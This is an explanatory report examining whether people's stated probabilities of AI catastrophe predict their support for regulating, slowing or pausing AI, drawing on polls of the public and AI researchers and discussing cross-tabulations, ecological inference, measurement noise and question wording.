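# Do stated probabilities of AI catastrophe predict the policies people prefer? The survey evidence

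## The question, and the data needed to answer it

A stated probability of AI catastrophe, or P(doom), is the chance a person gives, as a number, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Pollsters and academics have asked AI researchers, forecasters and the general public versions of this question. They often also ask whether AI development should speed up, continue as it is, be regulated, slow down, pause or stop permanently. Restraint means policies that regulate, slow, pause or permanently ban AI development. A pause is a temporary halt to developing more powerful systems.

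Many people expect someone's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to predict the policies they prefer. Restraint delays medical advances, reduces income and perhaps gives a rival country the lead, but it is supposed to lower the chance of disaster. Someone who puts that chance at one in five should accept much greater losses than someone who puts it at one in a million. Public argument also tends to link the danger to the case for restraint. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described how a researcher quit the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, so the warning and the proposal reached the public more or less together.

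A person's estimate of the risk doesn't by itself determine which policies they prefer. Someone can put the risk at 20% and still oppose a pause because they think other countries would ignore it, or because they expect the benefits of AI to be worth the risk. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched can still want strict regulation because they worry about jobs or fraud. Finding out how often people reason in these ways requires data that record both the risk estimate and the policy preferences of each person.

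### Four groups of respondents

Suppose a survey asks both questions, and an analyst picks a cut-off between high and low estimates and another between restraint and no restraint. Every respondent then falls into one of four groups:

- high estimate, wants restraint
- high estimate, does not want restraint
- low estimate, wants restraint
- low estimate, does not want restraint

If the estimate predicted policy preferences perfectly, nobody would combine a high estimate with opposition to restraint, or a low estimate with support for it. Real surveys will include people of both kinds, so the useful comparison is between the share wanting restraint among people with high estimates and the share among people with low ones. The estimate predicts policy preferences well if these shares are far apart and poorly if they are nearly equal, however many people have high estimates and want restraint.

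A cross-tabulation is a table that counts the people in each group. When the answers are numbers or graded scales, researchers often summarize the table with a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two answers rise and fall together. At 1 the answers rise together along a straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes along with variation in the other, so an r of 0.3 corresponds to 9%.

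Survey reports more often summarize each question separately. For probability estimates, they give the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people say 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5%, although the average is about 13% and one person said 50%. For policy questions, they give the percentage of all respondents who chose each answer. These summaries don't show which policies people with high or low estimates preferred.

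### What two totals can and cannot show

A poll from the same month as Amodei's appeal illustrates the problem. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13-15 September 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.2 percentage points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a news-agency account of the results, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency's Chinese service, adds that 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none and the rest could not answer. In the same poll, 48% agreed that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits.

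About 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, and nearly half wanted a pause, but these totals don't show whether the people who were worried were more likely to want a pause. Respondents also described the risk in words rather than as a probability, and answers to both questions are sensitive to wording.

The totals do not support that conclusion. Respondents outside the worried 63%, including those who could not answer, make up 37% of the sample. Even if all of them supported a pause, the remaining 11 points of the 48% total support would have to come from worried respondents. It is also possible that every pause supporter is worried. The share of the sample that is both worried and in favor of a pause can therefore be anything from 11% to 48%. Dividing by 63% gives pause support among the worried, which can be anything from 17% to 76%.

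The table below shows the two extremes and, between them, the case in which risk belief makes no difference. Each column matches the published totals exactly.

| | Smallest overlap | No link | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, wants a pause | 11% | 30% | 48% |
| Worried, does not | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Not worried, wants a pause | 37% | 18% | 0% |
| Not worried, does not | 0% | 19% | 37% |
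| Pause support among the worried | 17% | 48% | 76% |
| Pause support among everyone else | 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Correlation between the two answers (r) | -0.80 | 0 | 0.74 |

So the same two headline figures are compatible with a strong positive link, no link, or a strong negative link. Even in the strongest positive case, the correlation is below 1, because the 63% who are worried outnumber the 48% who support a pause. In 1950 the sociologist W. S. Robinson used a table of this shape to show that many different sets of numbers inside the table can produce the same totals, as *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* explains.

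In the left-hand column, every unworried American wants a pause and five in six worried Americans do not. Hardly anyone would believe this, but the reason for ruling it out is a prior belief that worry leads to support for a pause, which is the claim being tested. Anyone who uses that belief to narrow the range assumes the answer. The middle column is also much harder to dismiss.

The totals constrain the answer even less for smaller groups. They are consistent with all of the 17% who were almost certain wanting a pause, or none of them. The same is true of the 22% who saw a small risk or none.

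Large groups have the opposite problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a release dated 30 September, reported in its headline that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. At least 59% of respondents must therefore hold both views, which means that at least 81% of the concerned back standards. This doesn't establish a link, because support among the unconcerned could be anywhere from 48% to 100%. When nearly everyone favours a policy, most of the worried will too, and little disagreement is left for risk belief to predict.

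The Politico poll also asked people to weigh AI safety against American leadership in AI. Sputnik reports that 43% found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in AI if making the systems safer required it, while 37% would accept the risk to keep the American lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's own summary, which describes respondents as "split" and notes that many, particularly Trump's voters, put weight on staying ahead of China. The question is valuable because it introduces one of the missing premises, the downside of restraint. But the overall percentages don't show whether the typical worried American would give up the lead for safety. Among the 63% who were worried, the share willing to fall behind could be anywhere from 10% to 68%, and the share who would run the risk to keep the lead could be as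 high as 59%.

Public First asked the same 2,064 people every question, so its data contain the counts for the four groups. Publishing those counts in one more table would replace the 17-76% range with a single number.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) shows how much a joint figure can add to separate totals as evidence about individuals. It reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Those totals alone would allow an overlap of anywhere from 0% to 6%. But the magazine also reported that 25% of voters thought extinction likely and did not rank AI among their top issues, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of the rest, and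 rounding makes those rates too close to tell apart. The finding concerns salience, or how high people rank an issue, which is different from policy preference because a voter can favour a pause and still vote on the cost of living.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

The weakest kind of evidence on whether people's probability estimates predict their policy preferences is a pair of totals, one for how many people gave a certain estimate and one for how many favored a certain policy. The totals limit how many people could have done both, but the limits are usually too wide to be useful.

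Differences between groups are somewhat better evidence. Harris voters in the Politico poll were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk, by 70% to 60%, and more likely to want a pause, by 58% to 44%. One would expect this pattern if worry drives policy preferences, but the gap in pause support is larger than worry alone would predict. If voters of either party who gave the same risk answer supported a pause at the same rate, say 60% of the worried and 30% of everyone else, ten extra points of worry would produce three extra points of pause support. The actual gap is 14 points. Even if every worried voter and no unworried one wanted a pause, worry could account for only ten of them. Subgroup margins of error are wider than 2.2 points, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but sampling error is unlikely to explain most of an 11-point shortfall. Landymore adds that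 the "almost certain" answer was equally common among Harris and Trump voters. Something other than risk belief, perhaps party itself or concern about China, seems to affect the policy answers.

Group comparisons can even show the opposite of the relationship among individuals. Robinson's own example was literacy in the American states. As *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* recounts, states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy rates, yet foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate. That can happen if immigrants settle in states where most of their neighbours can read. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring an individual relationship from a group-level one the ecological fallacy. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that relied on county averages, illustrates it with sixteen invented people in four groups. Two variables correlate at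 0.998 across the four group averages but at -0.072 across the sixteen people, and within each group, people who score higher on one variable tend to score lower on the other. The same problem can arise when comparing worry and support for a pause across countries, age brackets or parties, so a chart of national averages proves little about any one citizen.

After Robinson, social scientists largely abandoned this kind of inference. *An evaluation of the performance and suitability of R × C methods* attributes the change partly to Robinson's paper and partly to the spread of mass surveys, which let researchers ask individuals directly. Surveys about AI also ask individuals directly, but when pollsters publish only the totals for each party or age group, readers are left with group data, as electoral researchers were before 1950.

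The question as posed calls for data that link each person's probability estimate to their policy preferences. A cross-tabulation or correlation of the two answers shows whether people who give high estimates also tend to want restraint. That is enough for prediction, because guessing a stranger's view of a pause from their P(doom) requires knowing how closely the two are related, but not why.

This is not enough to establish causation. People may settle on a policy first and then give an estimate that suits it, or a third attitude may shape both answers. Distrust of AI companies is an obvious candidate, though its effect could go in either direction. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction are sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Someone in the second group might well dismiss the risk and still want tighter limits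 on the companies. Researchers can control for such attitudes statistically, but only if they asked about them.

Experiments can show what a warning causes. Researchers show a random half of their respondents an argument or a piece of evidence that ought to raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, then ask everyone about policy. If the treated half gives higher estimates and supports restraint more than the other half, the warning caused both differences. But it may have changed policy views by some other route, for instance by making readers angry at the companies. If the estimate barely changes, the experiment provides almost no evidence about how a higher estimate would affect policy views.

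Surveys that question the same people again months later can show whether those who raised their estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe also became more supportive of restricting AI, although an event between the surveys may have changed both answers. Two polls of different samples can show that worry and support for a pause both rose across the country, but not whether they rose in the same people.

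## What a stated probability of catastrophe measures

An estimate of 10% is a useful guide to someone's policy preferences only if 10% means roughly the same thing from one respondent to the next, and often it doesn't. Researchers ask about different events, set different deadlines, build in different assumptions and collect answers in different forms, but the results are all called P(doom).

### Event, deadline, assumptions and answer format

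In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked specialists in particular risks and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, to estimate the chances of two sizes of disaster by 2100. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction, from any cause, at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. For a "catastrophe", the figures were 9% and 20%. FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, explained in an interview that a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Someone asked by a pollster whether AI could "destroy humanity" may have either event in mind.

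The deadline can matter as much. In a later FRI study, a group sceptical of AI risk put the danger from AI by 2100 at 0.1%. Over the next 1,000 years, they gave a 30% chance to a wider set of AI disasters, such as extinction or the loss of half the population. Part of the increase comes from the wider definition, but anyone who knew only the 0.1% would think this group saw almost no danger in AI.

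Some questions also tell respondents to assume a particular future. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if machines ever outperform humans at everything, but think there is a 50% chance that such machines will exist. If that is the only route to catastrophe, their overall estimate is 5%. Other researchers ask panels to assume slow or rapid AI progress before they forecast.

Questions about P(doom) usually don't specify what to assume about policy, which makes the answers hard to link to policy preferences. Suppose a person thinks unregulated AI would carry a 30% risk of extinction but expects governments to agree on a strict treaty that cuts the risk to 3%. Their P(doom) is about 3%, yet they may strongly favor restraint. Another person who thinks the risk is 3% whatever governments do would give the same number, but that risk would give them no reason to want the treaty. The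 case for a policy depends on how much it would lower the risk, which a single probability doesn't show.

Some surveys let respondents give any number, while others offer bands such as "under 10%" or words such as "moderate". Bands and words lose information. Someone who thinks the chance is 9% and someone who thinks it is one in a million both tick "under 10%", and two people who call a risk "moderate" may mean very different probabilities.

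### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known estimates from AI researchers come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the October 2023 wave. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, about 18,500 working addresses. They offered $50 for a survey that took around 16 minutes, and 2,778 people (15%) responded.

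Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. None of the three asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist.

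| What respondents put a probability on | People asked | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% (mean 9%) | 38% |

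The answers are broadly similar, but the median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, and 47% gave 10% or more on the general question, compared with 51% on the loss-of-control question. Chance could have produced that gap, and the medians exaggerate it because respondents favour round numbers. The median on the general question was 5%, so at most 3% of respondents can have picked anything between 5% and 10%, and a shift of a few people across the halfway point was enough to double the median.

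When the question included the 100-year deadline, the share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, and the median did not change. Perhaps most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within 100 years, or perhaps many treated the question as a general one about how dangerous AI is and paid little attention to the deadline.

Researchers in the same survey were sensitive to wording on other matters. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better than humans, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. A job is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Respondents asked to name the year for a given probability expected high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, while those asked to name the probability for a given year expected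 it in 34.

Some respondents who gave a high probability to extinction were still optimistic overall. About two thirds of those surveyed thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Someone who gives a 10% chance to extinction and a 40% chance to a great flourishing of humanity has reasons both to slow AI development and to speed it up.

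These figures describe opinion in late 2023. The mean on the "extremely bad" item fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. The organisers ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 they were still describing the results as forthcoming.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

An experiment by FRI gives the strongest reason to doubt that such numbers are settled beliefs. Alongside its tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, between the estimates of the superforecasters and the specialists.

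FRI then surveyed people from the same sample again. It showed them about ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million), and asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages. The median chance of extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and the median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million risk to about 270. An official who weighed the costs of a pause against expected deaths would reach opposite conclusions from the two sets of answers.

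FRI changed both the answer format and the example odds, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The format probably had some effect. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes evidence that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%", so someone expressing a given level of worry would choose a smaller chance in the "1 in X" format. But that effect is modest and can hardly explain a difference by a factor of several hundred thousand.

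The example odds seem to have strongly influenced people's answers. In a follow-up, FRI removed the rarest events from the list. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people then chose the lowest number listed, apparently to say that extinction was about as unlikely as anything could be. On this reading, the original 2% was a common way of expressing "very unlikely" as a percentage.

It is also possible that the examples lowered people's answers to numbers they would not otherwise have endorsed. Karger thinks examples of rare events will probably make forecasts more accurate, but said that FRI did not yet know. As of September 2024, FRI had not tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists. The effect would probably be smaller for them, because they have more practice with probabilities and many had already formed a view, but nobody knows how much smaller.

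Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI at the research group AI Impacts, doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller. In the group's *FAQ*, Grace argued on 31 October 2025 that a person whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which would be a strange way to report a tiny probability. Grace adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of others. If exposure to more examples of rare events brought estimates down, theirs should have been lower.

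The college graduates' answers weaken the argument about whole numbers. Their median for extinction from any cause was exactly 5%, and it still dropped to 1 in 15 million. So either people do write 5% when they mean a minuscule chance, or they have no fixed probability in mind. The point about people who had thought more is better evidence because it concerns the researchers themselves. Those who had thought more gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought little. But people may think a lot about AI's dangers because they were already worried, as Grace and colleagues concede for a similar comparison.

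### Do the questions presuppose danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming headline. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard AI as a threat to human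 survival.

The complaint that the question assumes high-level machine intelligence is fair for the "extremely bad" item, whose answers are conditional probabilities that newspapers could easily mistake for overall ones. It doesn't apply to the three extinction questions, whose answers were, if anything, higher. Van Erven's complaint applies to all of these questions. AI Impacts itself lists the related weakness that the questions don't separate the probability of literal extinction from that of disempowerment, and some written comments suggest that respondents often had other disasters in mind.

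AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that worried researchers were especially likely to take its survey. The response rate was 15%, compared with the roughly 10% expected for a mailing of more than 20,000, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end. The median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried. Most importantly, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to campaign about the subject.

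So enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the 5%. It is harder to rule out that sceptics stayed away, as Dietterich did. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering a question, and about 85% of those invited did not take part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, suspected that senior people would be too busy to reply, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as others to take part. Among those who did, however, seniority made little difference to the estimates.

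Much of this dispute affects the headline figure more than the link between estimates and policy preferences. If the wording added five points to everyone's estimate, the correlation with any policy question would stay the same, because a correlation depends on how people differ from one another. Missing respondents can distort the correlation. If most of them would have given tiny estimates and firmly opposed slowing AI, their absence would make the link look weaker than it is. Errors that raise some people's answers and lower others' distort it more.

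### How noise hides a real link

A question's reliability is the correlation between the answers a large group of people would give if asked it twice, having forgotten their first answers but not changed their minds. If everyone gave the same answer both times, the reliability would be 1. If it is 0.5, half of the variation in the answers comes from lasting differences between people, and the other half is noise, such as from misreading the question or choosing a number because it was round.

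Noise spreads the answers out without making the estimate and the policy preference move together any more than they did before. Since r is the amount by which two answers move together, divided by how widely each is spread, noise in either one shrinks it:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the estimate × reliability of the policy answer)

Suppose the true correlation between people's risk beliefs and their policy preferences is 0.6, and the survey questions measuring them have reliabilities of 0.5 for probability and 0.7 for policy. The survey would then find a correlation of about 0.35, which is 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.7). The shared variation would fall from 36% to 13%. The table keeps the policy question's reliability at 0.7 and varies the probability question's.

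| Reliability of the probability question | Observed r if the true r is 0.6 | Observed r if the true r is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

These reliabilities are illustrations. With measured reliabilities, a researcher can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. ESPAI's public, anonymised responses can provide a rough reliability estimate for AI researchers, because nearly all respondents answered two questions about very bad outcomes. The correlation between the two answers would probably overstate reliability somewhat, since people try to be consistent within a single sitting.

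For predicting policy preferences, the observed correlation of 0.35 is the right measure, because only the noisy stated probabilities are available. The corrected 0.6 describes how closely the underlying attitudes are related. Noise of this kind cannot create a correlation where none exists, because it only multiplies the true correlation by some factor.

A few high estimates can also dominate r, because 0.001% and 1% are almost the same on a percentage scale, while 40% and 80% are far apart. FRI's experiment would matter much less if an analyst used only the order of people's answers, provided that those who gave the highest percentages also gave the shortest odds. The published medians don't show whether they did.

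### Forecast or expression of concern

The formula assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. This assumption fails if people use a probability to express an attitude, such as support for a pause. The observed correlation would then be higher than the formula predicts, even if the estimate had little influence on the preference.

Karger recalls a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan claimed to be an optimist and then said maybe 15%, which is about forty times the median superforecaster's final estimate for extinction from AI by 2100. That is an alarming forecast, but Khan evidently meant it as reassurance, and anyone who inferred a policy preference from the number alone would probably be wrong. Dietterich doubted that most of the researchers who answered ESPAI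 had done a careful risk analysis, and only about a tenth of them said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of advanced AI.

The forecasting tournament provides a more systematic hint that people may use stated probabilities to express concern. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. Long-range questions leave more room to express concern, because a forecast about next year will soon be checked and one about 2100 won't be for decades. But sincere forecasts would show the same pattern, since people who worry about AI mostly worry about systems more powerful than those that existed in 2022, and had no particular reason to expect anything extreme in the next year or two.

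## What a stated policy preference measures

Policy answers need the same scrutiny as probability estimates. Pollsters count people as supporters of restraint when they have agreed to anything from unspecified "rules" to a permanent ban, and someone can easily support one of these and oppose another. The policies in the main surveys are roughly these, from mild to strict:

- regulation in general, whatever the rules might be
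- safety standards that companies must meet while they continue to develop AI
- a slower pace of development
- a pause until more powerful systems have passed some test of safety
- a permanent ban

A question's place on this list depends on who would have to comply, how long the policy would last and what it would cost. Pollsters often leave some of this out, and respondents then fill in the missing details in different ways.

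### The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026

Quinnipiac University asked the same 1,202 American adults about several of these policies on 24-27 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. In the poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

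In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll then offered four options for what AI companies in the United States should do about the pace of development. Slowing down was the most popular, with 47%, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

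A reporter could therefore accurately put support for restraint at 91%, 86%, 77% or 30%. "Guardrails" could mean almost any rule, including rules that companies write for themselves. The question about standards is more specific, because it includes who must comply and the prospect of slower development. But it doesn't specify how demanding the standards would be or how much development would slow. An engineer who thinks today's tests are nearly good enough and a campaigner who wants tests that no current company could pass can both support such standards.

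The question about pace concerns what companies should do, not what the government should make them do. Someone who wants companies to stop voluntarily but opposes a law forcing them to can choose "stop". The question also covers only companies in the United States, so a person who wants a worldwide halt but not a unilateral one has no option that fits. The end point of a halt is vague too. Companies already evaluate the safety of their systems to some extent, so one respondent may picture a halt of a few weeks and another a halt of ten years. Claims Journal described respondents who chose a slowdown or a stop as favoring "slowing or stopping AI development altogether", which many readers would take to include a ban.

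Questions about regulation in general reveal even less about which policies people want. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 74% of adults thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Someone who wants a few modest rules and believes that none exist would give the same answer as someone who wants a ban. Polls on the pace of AI development, such as the one reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), don't ask what anyone should do about it.

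### Support for a pause from 21% to 82%

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that polls the public about AI, ran the cleanest test of how much the wording matters. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10-11 June 2026, and its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full questions. One option is labelled "Ban" but describes a pause. Building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved such systems safe.

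AIPI offered this pause against two alternatives. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the pause and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, only 21% chose the pause and 66% chose the guardrails. At least 42% of the sample therefore chose the pause in the first question but not in the second. AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% mainly as a rejection of leaving AI unregulated, which seems right. Support for banning local data centers also fell, from 57% when the alternative was data centers without AI rules to 38% when the alternative included guardrails.

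In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. This is close to the pause that 21% chose, but respondents only had to agree or disagree, and some people tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement. Some may also have thought that smarter-than-human AI was decades away, in which case the rule would not restrict companies for now.

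Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the firm's survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. Respondents rated several approaches separately, on a scale from strong support to strong opposition. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of the sample must have supported both, although the two policies are incompatible. They presumably thought either would be better than what companies are doing now.

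The table shows how support for a pause varies with the end point and the alternative.

| Survey | When the pause would end | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | When research proves more powerful systems safe | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | When safety can be evaluated | Three other options, including a slowdown | 30% |
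| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | No end point reported | Continuing for the benefits | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | When research proves more powerful systems safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | When safety is proven | None (support or oppose) | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | When companies can demonstrate control of smarter-than-human AI | None (agree or disagree) | 82% |

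The surveys differ in date, sample and method, so wording explains only part of the gap between any two organisations' figures. Comparing figures within the AIPI survey avoids this problem, and those figures alone range from 21% to 82%.

How strict a pause is also depends on what would end it. Someone who thinks nobody can ever prove an AI system safe should see "until safety is proven" as a permanent ban. In a Bryson Gillette survey that asked about a ban more directly, 30% thought superhuman AI, meaning systems far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks, should never be developed, and about 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The combined share fell from 64% to 56% for "expert-level" AI, which only matches skilled humans, so answers also depend on which systems people have in mind.

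### Naming the price

Fox News surveyed 1,001 registered voters on 12-15 December 2025. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported that about eight in ten preferred careful development of AI to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The question mentions China only as a reason to go fast, so voters could avoid the trade-off by choosing careful development and assuming that the United States would keep its lead anyway.

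Quinnipiac got a similar result with a similar question. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, and 14% chose innovation. But 69% also said it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least half of all respondents held both views. Claims Journal notes that the poll doesn't show which goal they would give up.

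Politico's poll earlier that month described falling behind other countries as the tradeoff for safety, and the margin was only 43% to 37%. The samples were different, but a drop from a 67-point lead to a six-point lead is too large for sampling error to explain. People's answers to the milder questions are a poor guide to whether they would accept a real loss.

Fox News also didn't specify who would make development careful. When it asked who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the tech industry and about 10% thought nobody should regulate it. Even if every voter who preferred rapid development belonged to one of these groups, roughly 18% of the sample must have wanted a careful approach without a government body in charge. Many of these voters might oppose a law requiring care.

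The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents much more information before they answered. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes its survey of 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. Respondents read background information and then a proposal to require new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, to pass a test by the government or an independent body before going into general use. They then judged five pairs of arguments, one pair at a time, each with an argument for the proposal followed by one against it.

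Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, but between 59% and 69% found each opposing argument convincing. The opposing arguments included higher costs for consumers, slower innovation and too much power for federal officials. After evaluating the arguments, 79% favored the proposal and 20% opposed it. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated it above 5. At least 9% of the sample therefore favored a proposal they considered no better than tolerable.

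The Maryland respondents were briefed first, so the figure is better evidence than a one-line question could be that support survives the main objections, but worse evidence of what people think without a briefing, which most voters will never get. It also doesn't measure support for policies against catastrophe, because the proposal is about loans, jobs and insurance. Someone who gives human extinction a probability of zero has as much reason as anyone else to want the proposed tests.

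### Who asked the questions

A sponsor's aims can influence which policies a survey includes, how it describes them and which results make the headline. Quinnipiac University pays for all of its polls, according to a July 2026 methods sheet (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and no item in its September poll obviously favors one side of the AI debate. The Program for Public Consultation is also part of a university and directed its own survey. Fox News hired one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, which should limit partisan slant, but the Fox question presented China only as a reason to hurry.

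The Future of Life Institute has a clearer stake, because it organised the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. Respondents to Bryson Gillette's survey read that many AI researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to superhuman AI quickly, perhaps within weeks. They also read about the enormous benefits that supporters expect, but the warning about speed probably made a pause look more urgent. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reported that 64% "would like to see" an immediate pause. That figure includes people who somewhat support a pause, and slow, regulated development was more popular.

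The AI Policy Institute ran its own survey, and its polling supports a campaign for legislation. In the institute's *New Polling* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network cited its polls as evidence that "we need AI legislation now". The June report led with the popularity of mandatory standards. A group that wanted a pause could have used the same data and led with the 63% who preferred a pause to no regulation.

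AIPI also wrote that its central questions presented regulation together with the argument against it. Some of its questions did, but the three that compared guardrails, a pause and no regulation listed no drawbacks of regulation. The guardrails option listed benefits, such as preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons. This probably helped guardrails beat both alternatives.

### How the choice of question changes the link

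The same risk belief can appear to predict policy preferences well or poorly, depending on the policy question. The table below illustrates this with Quinnipiac's question about pace. The totals match the published ones, but the breakdown by level of concern about human survival is invented.

| Concern about human survival | Share of sample | Stop | Slow down | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned | 38% | 50% | 42% | 8% |
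| Somewhat concerned | 35% | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 27% | 8% | 37% | 55% |
| Whole sample | 100% | 30% | 47% | 23% |

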